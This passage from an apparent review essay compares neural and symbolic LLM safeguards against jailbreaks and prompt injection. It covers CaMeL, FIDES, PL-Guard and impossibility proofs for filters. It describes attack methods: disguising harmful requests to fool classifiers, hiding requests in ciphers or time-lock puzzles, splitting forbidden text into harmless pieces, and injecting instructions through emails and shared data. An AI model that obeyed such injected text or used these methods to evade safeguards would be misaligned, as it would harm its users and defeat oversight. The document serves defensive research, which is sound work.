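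They tried several rules on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all rewritten as indirect questions:

| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a trained classifier | 39.2% | 0% |
| Block if all 134 features are on | 0% | 0% |
| Block if any feature is on | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Block if at least 8 features are on at the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

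The last rule blocked twice as many harmful prompts as the trained classifier, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Half of the test prompts were harmful, a much higher share than in normal use. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, then among 100,000 requests the rule would block 79 harmful ones and about 21,600 harmless ones. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 50 requests in 100,000. Aswal and Hudelot also tried many settings for each rule and kept the best, apparently using the same test prompts, so the rules might do worse on new prompts. They did not test adaptive attacks.

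The rules did little of the reasoning that the skeptics had hoped for. Of the 134 features, 131 responded strongly to the same broad category, "illegal and dangerous activities". The best rule therefore counts votes from overlapping features rather than combining separate concepts into a conclusion. The features also came from the model's first layer, which mostly captures simple properties of the text, so the system may work more like a sophisticated word list than a policy.

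### The grounding problem

All three hybrids depend on a neural model to translate text into something that rules can process. A simple example shows what happens when an attacker goes after that step. Suppose a policy has one rule:

a reply is a violation if the request is about making a weapon and the reply gives usable steps

A language model gives the first condition a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0.8. If the two are independent, the probability of a violation is

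0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

and the system blocks anything above 0.5. The attacker now presents the request as a question about cleaning laboratory equipment and gets the same reply. The second score stays at 0.8, but the first falls to 0.4:

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The system now allows the reply. The rule is correct and the program applied it correctly both times, so a proof that the logic is sound would not have helped. The attacker only had to fool the language model, the component the skeptics distrust.

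Adding conditions to a rule can make the attacker's job easier. Three conditions that each score 0.8 multiply to 0.512, and lowering one of them to 0.78 brings the product below 0.5. Alternative rules that lead to the same verdict help the defender, because the attacker has to get past all of them.

PL-Guard's published failure follows this pattern. The request was for another person's official record. The language model scored "the request is harmful" at 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" at 0.107, so ProbLog calculated a 0.006 probability of unsafe help, and the system let the reply through. Chatterji and colleagues blame the scores and the list of predicates, since none of the predicates covered other people's records or whether the user had permission to see them. They add that XSTest's label is debatable here, because the reply only directed the user to the appropriate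 government office. A person can use these numbers to see what went wrong, which is an advantage over an unexplained verdict, but only after the system has made the mistake.

R²-Guard takes scores from LlamaGuard and OpenAI's moderation tool, which are vulnerable in the same way. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced the two tools' detection by 24% to 37%.

Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, provide a way to separate the two halves of the task. Their system, Logitext, splits a content policy into clauses. A language model judges each clause, and a logic solver combines the answers. Under one of their policies, a message is disruptive if

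C₁ and C₂ and (C₃ or C₄ or C₅)

where C₁ means that it addresses a group, C₂ that the group is defined by a trait such as nationality, and the others that it contains bias, violence or genocide. "Americans love ice cream" meets the first two conditions and none of the others, so it is allowed.

Oh and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but they compared this division of labour with a language model that handled the whole policy by itself. The solver improved classification a lot for small models but less for stronger ones. A guardrail mainly classifies, so the logic adds least to the models that most need protection, and judging the clauses remains the difficulty. The solver was far better at listing all the combinations of clauses that would break a policy. GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations the solver found. These lists might help developers generate more varied training examples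 for a learned classifier.

Some systems with logical names do not use a solver. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "logical self-reflection" to mean training a classifier to reason about an attacker's intent, so their system is neural.

### Several analysers and a veto

Goertzel would deal with the grounding problem by letting any one of several independent analysers veto a reply, and by having the system refuse when the analysis fails. In the weapon example, if a second analyser still gave the first condition 0.9, the violation score would stay at 0.72 and the system would block the reply.

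As Goertzel recognises, this works only if the analysers make different mistakes. R²-Guard's pooled detectors come close to a test of that condition, because the pool flags a request if any of its detectors gives a high enough score in any category. Three of the detectors, from different developers, caught 31.4%, 35.9% and 49.1% of PAIR's prompts on their own. If their misses had been independent, at least one of the three would have caught

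1 − 0.686 × 0.641 × 0.509 = 78%

The whole pool caught only 55.7%. PAIR uses feedback to revise its prompts, so some of the shortfall may come from attacks that adapted to the pool, and some from weaknesses the detectors share. Either would make a veto less effective. Goertzel could reply that the detectors are all learned text classifiers, and he wants a wider mixture that includes programs for running and tracing code.

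Refusing when analysis fails is sensible, but it only works if the system detects the failure. In PL-Guard's privacy case, the scores of 0.060 and 0.107 looked like confident findings that nothing was wrong. Goertzel's separate confidence score would help if the analysers could estimate it reliably. Chatterji and colleagues warn that their own scores are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.06 does not necessarily mean a 6% chance.

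The rule could also block many harmless requests. If the analysers could not understand 2% of them, the system would refuse 2,000 in every 100,000, 40 times as many as Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged. Goertzel's partial answers and identity checks would reduce this problem, but nobody has measured how often the analysis would fail.

### Code, robots and laboratory instructions

Grounding is easiest for software, because an analyser can run it and observe the effects. But attackers can write malicious programs that appear harmless during a test, and Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as a field where virus writers constantly try to evade analysis. Even when a test shows what a program does, deciding whether that is malicious requires context, since ransomware and backup software may both encrypt files and contact an outside server.

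Robots are another favourable case. Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard, which turns safety rules into formal requirements that suit the robot's surroundings. It then corrects any plan that breaks them, using temporal logic, which can express what must happen always, eventually or never. Under the worst jailbreaks they considered, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans, and they report that RoboGuard also withstood adaptive attacks. This is the best result for a hybrid against jailbreaks. However, a robot's plan already consists of definite actions and places, so the logic has something exact to check. So does the program code that *GuardAgent*, by Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, generates to check software agents.

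Prose about chemistry or biology usually contains nothing so exact for logic to check, and no agreed formal definition separates harmful advice from ordinary science. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that logic also cannot fully express some terms in their content policies, such as "hateful". PL-Guard's rule for chemical, biological and medical dangers only combines two judgements made by a language model, one about the request and one about whether the reply gives details.

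A program could still check some facts exactly, such as whether a substance is on a list of controlled chemicals, but another step would first have to identify the substance. In Anthropic's public challenge, attackers replaced the name of a nerve agent with "water", which a list lookup alone would miss.

### Mathematical limits on filters

Some researchers have asked whether a reliable filter is possible at all. Glukhov and colleagues give three arguments that it is not.

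Their first argument concerns filters that judge what a program does. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although checking programs is very hard in practice too. The theorem also allows for a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, which is the drawback of Goertzel's rule about failed analysis.

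The second argument concerns filters that read only a model's reply:

1. Suppose the filter allows reply A, a soup recipe, and blocks reply B, instructions for a weapon.
2. The user tells the model to use a reversible code that turns B into A.
3. When the model sends A, the user decodes it and obtains B. For this user, A is as harmful as B, so the filter ought to block A.
4. The same reasoning applies to every reply the filter allows, so it must block everything or allow everything.

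The proof assumes that the model can apply any code it receives and that the filter does not know which code the user has. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the code there, as Anthropic's exchange classifier can. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover such filters.

Their third argument is that a user can collect a harmful answer in harmless pieces. Someone who wants to spy on a victim's typing could ask in separate conversations for an email that invites people to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Even a filter that allows only the replies "yes" and "no" can leak an entire forbidden text, because the user can ask whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000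 questions. This works only if the model produces the same hidden text each time, and the more practical method of requesting separate components works only if the user already knows how they fit together. Monitoring a user's whole history, as Goertzel proposes, makes this harder, though an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a related conclusion. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers. One kind requires squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

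x → x² → x⁴ → x⁸ → …

Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps can't be run in parallel. The puzzle's creator knows the two primes whose product is N and can take a shortcut. An attacker could hide a harmful request in such a puzzle. If the puzzle takes ten million steps to solve and the filter has time for only one million, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and follows the request.

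Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some model and some source of harmful prompts will defeat every filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings during use. They also designed the model for the purpose and admit its behaviour may be contrived. Nobody has shown that Claude or GPT-5.6 would solve such a puzzle and obey what it contained, but ciphers that a large model can read and a small filter can't are a milder version of the same problem. Another theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but depends on a specially constructed definition of harm.

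These results apply to symbolic filters as much as to neural ones. The proofs limit a filter's information and running time, but they do not depend on whether it uses learned parameters or logical rules. If anything, the results are a bigger problem for Goertzel, whose design deliberately separates generating an answer from judging it. Ball and colleagues conclude that "intelligence cannot be separated from judgment" and that filters need access to the model's internals. Anthropic's activation probe and LLMSymGuard both have that access. Goertzel argues that open-weight models would give it to every verifier, but he concedes that attackers would also have the weights and could tune their attacks against a probe.

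## Prompt injection: defences built on explicit rules

Explicit rules have so far helped only modestly against requests for harmful content. The strongest evidence for a non-neural remedy comes from defences against prompt injection that use ordinary code to track where each piece of text came from.

### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the site asks for a name, an attacker can enter a name followed by a command to delete the records, and the database runs the attacker's command along with the site's own. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name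 separately. The database then treats everything entered as the name as data, even if it includes a command.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. Developers can wrap outside text in tags or train the model to prioritize the user's instructions, but the model still uses all the text to predict the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only reduce the risk from a language model. The post recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which limit what the surrounding system can do even if an attacker has fooled the model.

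### How CaMeL handles a redirected payment

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described CaMeL, the best-known safeguard of this type, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on the two-model design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged language model plans the work and can call tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined one reads outside text but cannot call tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan line by line and checks each action.

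Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in the latest email from Rosa, a builder. An attacker has sent an email in Rosa's name that gives the attacker's account number as her new one and contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The steps below follow Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, which uses a similar example about a meeting reminder.

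1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. From these alone, it writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Rosa")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the email as untrusted, because it came from outside.
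3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return an amount and an account number. The instruction to forward bank statements has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything and this model cannot add one. But the false account number may well fool it, so suppose that it returns the attacker's account.
4. The interpreter records that the account number came from the email, so the number is untrusted too.
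5. Before sending any money, the interpreter checks a policy. It might allow payments only to accounts that the user has saved or typed in. The attacker's account is neither, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it.

In Willison's original design, nothing checked the values that the quarantined model returned, so the attacker would have received the money. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and introduced the labels and policies to address it.

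### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's central guarantee is that outside text cannot add actions to the agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information determine a program, and the agent can do only what that program contains. CaMeL also enforces its policies on every tool call. Neither protection depends on how the attacker words the injection.

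Outside text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the plan is to pay the bill only when it is overdue, a false claim in the email that it is overdue can trigger the payment. Outside text can also corrupt the data. A policy that covers only the recipient would not stop an email from changing the amount Rosa receives, and an injected instruction could make the quarantined model write a misleading summary.

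The policies are another weak point, because somebody has to write and maintain them, and users who constantly have to approve actions may stop reading the requests. Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen that did not just add more AI, but he was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Debenedetti and colleagues say they have not fully solved prompt injection.

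The interpreter can also contain mistakes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several in CaMeL's data tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the user's balance is low, and then sends an email if the value is still "rich". CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when its value changes. If the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, and sending the email reveals that the balance is high. A second leak occurs because the loop that restarts failed programs is outside the part of the system that CaMeL tracks. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Twenty such answers are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million.

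The guarantee can also fail when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applications. They then asked the team to send a summary of some of the applications to a colleague. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, and neither changed its plan. But the second agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

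They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as a parameterised query keeps commands separate from data. In tests on five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the separate channels.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes and how often it carries out instructions hidden in the data. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 63.5% to 30.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of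 CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

The policies account for much of the loss. When Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policies switched off and 37.5% with them on. These figures are rough because there are only 16 banking tasks. Completion drops because in some tasks the user asks the agent to read a bill or a letter and do what it says, and the policy forbids letting outside text determine a payment.

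Planning in advance also has drawbacks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark built around changing situations, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models. Its attack success rate was also zero, as it would be for an agent that does nothing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write a program with loops and branches before it has any information about what will appear, and an attacker might steer the agent into any of the extra branches. CaMeL is also slow, as *ToolFence* (2026) notes, because a single task can require writing a program, repairing it and calling the quarantined model several times.

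CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a different benchmark, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had no policies switched on, so the drop would probably be larger in a real deployment.

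Garby and colleagues recovered some of the lost tasks with a system whose planner can approve a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose before it reads anything from outside. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the source of the data cannot separate the real bill from the false one, because both would arrive in the same file.

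### FIDES and the design patterns

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft researchers. Its planner decides on one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program in advance. The system gives every piece of data two labels. One shows whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

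Two rules then cover most attacks. The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. A single untrusted email in the planner's context would block almost every later action, so FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading the contents.

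Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text before it can continue. It can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether Rosa's email contains a bill. The attacker may be able to force a false "yes", but cannot fit a new instruction into a yes-or-no answer. The account number stays hidden and untrusted, and a policy can still block a payment to it.

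With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo that Costa and colleagues counted as genuine, while 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. They highlight that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of policies. But averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%, both with GPT-4o. FIDES fell furthest behind the unprotected agent in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks require the agent to read outside data before it can decide what to do.

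FIDES also guarantees less about secrets than its labels might suggest. It blocks direct transfers of confidential data, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would have prevented too many useful tasks.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for agents with narrower jobs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

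| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | The data in those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
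| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by reference | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first action, such as a database search |

A customer service bot that can only send people a link to their last order can use the action selector and stay nearly as useful, but a general assistant would lose much of its usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models.

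### Learned defences in 2026

Developers have also trained models to resist injections. Some methods fine-tune a model on examples in which the correct response is to ignore an instruction hidden in the data. Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI had already used for o1, teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. In March, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks for this training. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026), the paper on the same work, reports that a model trained on these tasks also became better at ignoring instructions injected through an agent's tools.

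Anthropic's models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Opus 5 followed in the summer of 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against its browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In another Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The benchmarks differ, so the Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 figures are not directly comparable.

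Some of the improvement comes from safeguards outside the model. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's newest safeguards. Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded within 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards.

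Rule-based defences can add little to the newest models' results on the standard tests. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks in the team version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. But these attacks were static, and the researchers note that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model.

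Learned filters can also cost as much as rules do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one called PIGuard on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter stopped every static attack, but a program that adapted its attacks got through in 8.2% of cases. The results for the three defences on AgentDojo were:

| Defence | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
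| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 0% |
| PIGuard | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5% | 54.4% | 0% static, 8.2% adaptive |

A learned defence that let no attacks through in testing might still fail against the next one. After 129 scenarios without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, even if future attacks resembled those in the test. With CaMeL, by contrast, an email cannot add a new action to the plan however many times the attacker tries, provided that the interpreter works correctly. This difference matters most when one successful attack would be very damaging, as with a large payment.

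*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when users leave more decisions to the agent. In the banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user had specified everything. CaMeL takes such decisions away from the agent by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything, which also explains why it does badly on open-ended work.

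### What production agents use

Most agents on the market rely mainly on learned defences. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents, reports that most defences in practical use are probabilistic, meaning that they make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses such defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the attack success rate falls to about zero when the company combines model training with probes that detect injections and a setting called Auto Mode. OpenAI trains its models against the automated attacker GPT-Red, but it has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026).

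Production agents also have some explicit rules, such as the list of approved addresses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but these are much simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. Google and Microsoft researchers designed those two systems, which does not show that either company's own assistants use them. One obstacle to using them is probably that agents complete fewer tasks. Another is that somebody has to label a company's data and write a policy for every tool.

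Outsiders cannot easily check how well the commercial defences work. VentureBeat compared safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI had published them for one, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

### Why the guarantees do not extend to jailbreaks

Suppose the user of a CaMeL assistant asks for instructions for making a nerve agent. If the privileged model complies, it writes a program that gets an answer from a language model and shows it to the user. Because the system trusts the user, no untrusted text has influenced the plan. The answer goes back to the same user, so no private data has reached an outsider, and the interpreter has nothing to block.

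This follows from the designers' aims. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and their main design, FIDES, checks its policies before tool calls but not before replies to the user. Someone could add a rule against showing hazardous text, but the system would need a way to identify it. Labelling text by its source would not help, because the model produces the hazardous instructions from its own parameters and not from a document that somebody could have labelled. A classifier would have to read the answer, and it would have the same grounding problem as the logic-based content guardrails. Permissions can still limit a jailbroken agent's actions, for example by keeping it out of other people's computers, but they cannot stop it from explaining something hazardous to its user.

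### Computer security or neurosymbolic AI?

These systems fit the definition of a hybrid method, since learned models write the plans and read the text while explicit rules determine which actions go ahead. But their ideas come from conventional computer security. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds temporal logic to CaMeL, traces its two main components to Willison's dual-model design and to research on capabilities, tags that control what a program may do with data. It cites a 1982 paper for capabilities. FIDES combines labels using a method that dates from the 1970s, and the flaw that Garby and colleagues found with the "rich" variable is a classic example from the same period.

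The rules also serve a different purpose from the one Marcus had in mind for symbols, which was to help a system reason about people, objects and events so that it could make sense of unfamiliar situations. CaMeL's interpreter only checks where a value came from and where it is going, without representing what a bill or a builder is. This check is useful because it works even when the language model has misunderstood everything.

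The skeptics still deserve some credit. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that their own interpreter tracks data correctly, which is the kind of formal verification Marcus had hoped for. Nobody can formally verify a model's judgement about an email. Marcus and Hamiel's advice to restrict what agents may do was also sound. But they published it in August 2025, after CaMeL and the design patterns had appeared, and security engineers had been restricting untrusted programs for decades.

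How many tasks a system can complete under these rules also depends on progress in neural networks. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68% under the same policies, because o1 was better at working with text it could not read.

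## What the neural character of the progress shows about the skeptics

Progress against jailbreaks came mostly from trained classifiers and better training, although explicit rules have worked well against prompt injection. There are two reasons to doubt that this counts against the skeptics. All the safeguards also contain written rules, fixed numbers and ordinary code, so they may not qualify as neural. And hardly any company is known to have tried symbolic methods against jailbreaks, so the progress may show little about how well those methods would work.

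### Taking a safeguard apart

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example because the company has published several ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system and measure the effect. The results in the table come from Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al.

| Part | Neural or symbolic? | Evidence that it lowers attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Explicit rules, but neural models interpret them | Adding training data based on the list of permitted topics improved robustness by over 40% |
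| Synthetic training data | Mostly neural, since language models write it | More data and more ways of varying it both helped |
| Trained classifiers | Neural | Attack success on one set of prompts fell from 14% to 0.5% |
| Thresholds and weights | Symbolic | A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests |
| Routing code | Symbolic | Screening in two stages cut costs but left the rate of serious vulnerabilities almost unchanged |
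| Account checks | Symbolic | No ablation in either paper |

A list of *permitted* topics helps to stop attacks because the developers set the classifier's threshold to keep false refusals below a limit. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, they have to raise the threshold to let the harmless questions through, and more attacks then get through too. With better examples of harmless chemistry, they can set a lower threshold and block more attacks.

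The written rules are the part that most resembles what the skeptics wanted. One rule, which has no exceptions, instructs the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the coded text says. But a fine-tuned language model applies this rule by judging the conversation, rather than a program that searches for ciphers, so an attacker has to fool a neural network to get past it.

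The thresholds and weights are explicit rules, but very simple ones. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, weighting the probe and the second classifier equally worked nearly as well as the best weighting. No choice of weights or threshold could compensate for scores that failed to separate harmful from harmless text.

Routing code contributed more than its row in the table suggests. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which it made by letting its standard input classifier keep reading while the model answered. It did not develop a new training method for this. Attackers found four ways to get all eight target questions answered under the old design, after an average of 27 hours each, but only one under the new design, after 100 hours. Some of that gain came from an engineer's decision about what the network should read. The comparison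 is imperfect because the new design also used a larger model to read replies and protected a different version of Claude.

Faulty code can also ruin a safeguard. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, a software error that released extra text after an alarm briefly looked like a universal jailbreak. But a safeguard is better classified by the part that tells harmful text from harmless text, which in this system is the classifiers. Depending on working code doesn't make it a hybrid, because every neural network runs on ordinary code and fails if that code is wrong, so by that standard nothing would count as neural.

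OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 have a similar structure. According to the security company NeuralTrust, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can trigger a pause in a reply while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. Learned models make these judgements, although code carries out the pause.

Account checks are the clearest exception. OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive security and biology capabilities for trusted defenders. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Once somebody has approved an account, a program can enforce the decision exactly. Such checks do not make Fable 5.1 harder to jailbreak, but they may let a developer keep strict classifiers for the public, because approved researchers have another way to do their work. Account checks are also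 the current safeguard closest to Goertzel's proposal, which relies on evidence about who is asking.

### What counts as a hybrid

On a narrow definition, a defence is a hybrid only if it includes a program that derives a conclusion from formal statements, and the defence gets clearly worse without that step. CaMeL plausibly qualifies, because its interpreter works out which data is untrusted and applies a policy to the result. PL-Guard has the right design, but its tests could not show that the logic improved its judgement. Anthropic's classifiers do not qualify, because comparing a score with a threshold involves no reasoning about what the text means.

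Marcus defines "neurosymbolic" much more broadly. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that a language model becomes neurosymbolic when it calls a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model has written. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who considers this obvious because an interpreter is "a symbolic system of enormous complexity". Marcus's main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, which showed that the model did much better on a difficult exam with tools than without them. He classed GPT-2 as a pure language model but doubted that GPT-4 was one, because he suspected that its guardrails included symbolic filters.

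Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church". They note in a footnote that people disagree about whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They leave the question open, although the verdict on jailbreak defences depends partly on the answer.

A taxonomy by the computer scientist Henry Kautz shows how many arrangements the word "neurosymbolic" can cover. The right-hand column gives the closest matches among the defences described so far, though some fit only loosely.

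| How the parts fit together | Closest match among the defences |
|---|---|
| Words go in, a neural network processes them as numbers, and words come out | Refusal training, harm classifiers |
| A symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine | CaMeL and, loosely, Anthropic's cascade |
| A neural network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic system reasons with them | PL-Guard, Goertzel's design |
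| Symbolic rules help to train a neural network | Loosely, Anthropic's written rules |
| Rules become part of the neural network's structure | Logic tensor networks |
| A neural network calls a symbolic system while it works | GuardAgent, which writes code to check other agents |

The first row includes every ordinary language model. *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022), a set of Arizona State University course slides, describes it as the current deep learning approach to language and generally not a topic of the course. If that row counted, the skeptics' remedy would be the same as the technology they criticise.

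Anthropic's cascade seems to belong in the second row, since ordinary code calls the classifiers. But that code only passes text along and compares numbers, which is much less than the search procedure does in AlphaGo, the slides' example for that row. AlphaGo plays Go by searching through possible moves with a neural network as a guide, and the search plays a large part in choosing the move.

The fourth row gives the skeptics a better case. Marcus regards training on the output of symbolic rules as an idea borrowed from neurosymbolic AI, and Anthropic's training data starts from rules. However, those rules are in plain English, and a language model interprets them to generate examples. This process is not symbolic in the same sense as a program that generates correct equations for a network to learn from.

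### How the definition changes the verdict

On the narrow definition, the progress against jailbreaks was neural. Marcus's definition counts the models as neurosymbolic whenever they can run code, but that does not show that symbolic methods produced the progress. A model may use Python to draw a chart and still rely entirely on learned parameters to refuse a request for a nerve agent. Anyone crediting symbolic methods with the gain would have to show that those methods contributed to the refusals.

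If a simple filter in the guardrails is enough to make a system a hybrid, as Marcus's remark about GPT-4 implies, then practically every commercial safeguard is a hybrid, and so is a spam filter that blocks every message above a certain score. The skeptics would then have been right about the remedy, but only because it included things developers were already doing.

A definition this broad leaves little of the prediction to test. The skeptics could credit any success to the symbolic part of a system and blame any failure on the neural part. Belle and Marcus write that neurosymbolic AI can largely "remain agnostic about how deep learning may mature". That is reasonable for a research programme, but it means that progress in deep learning can hardly count against it.

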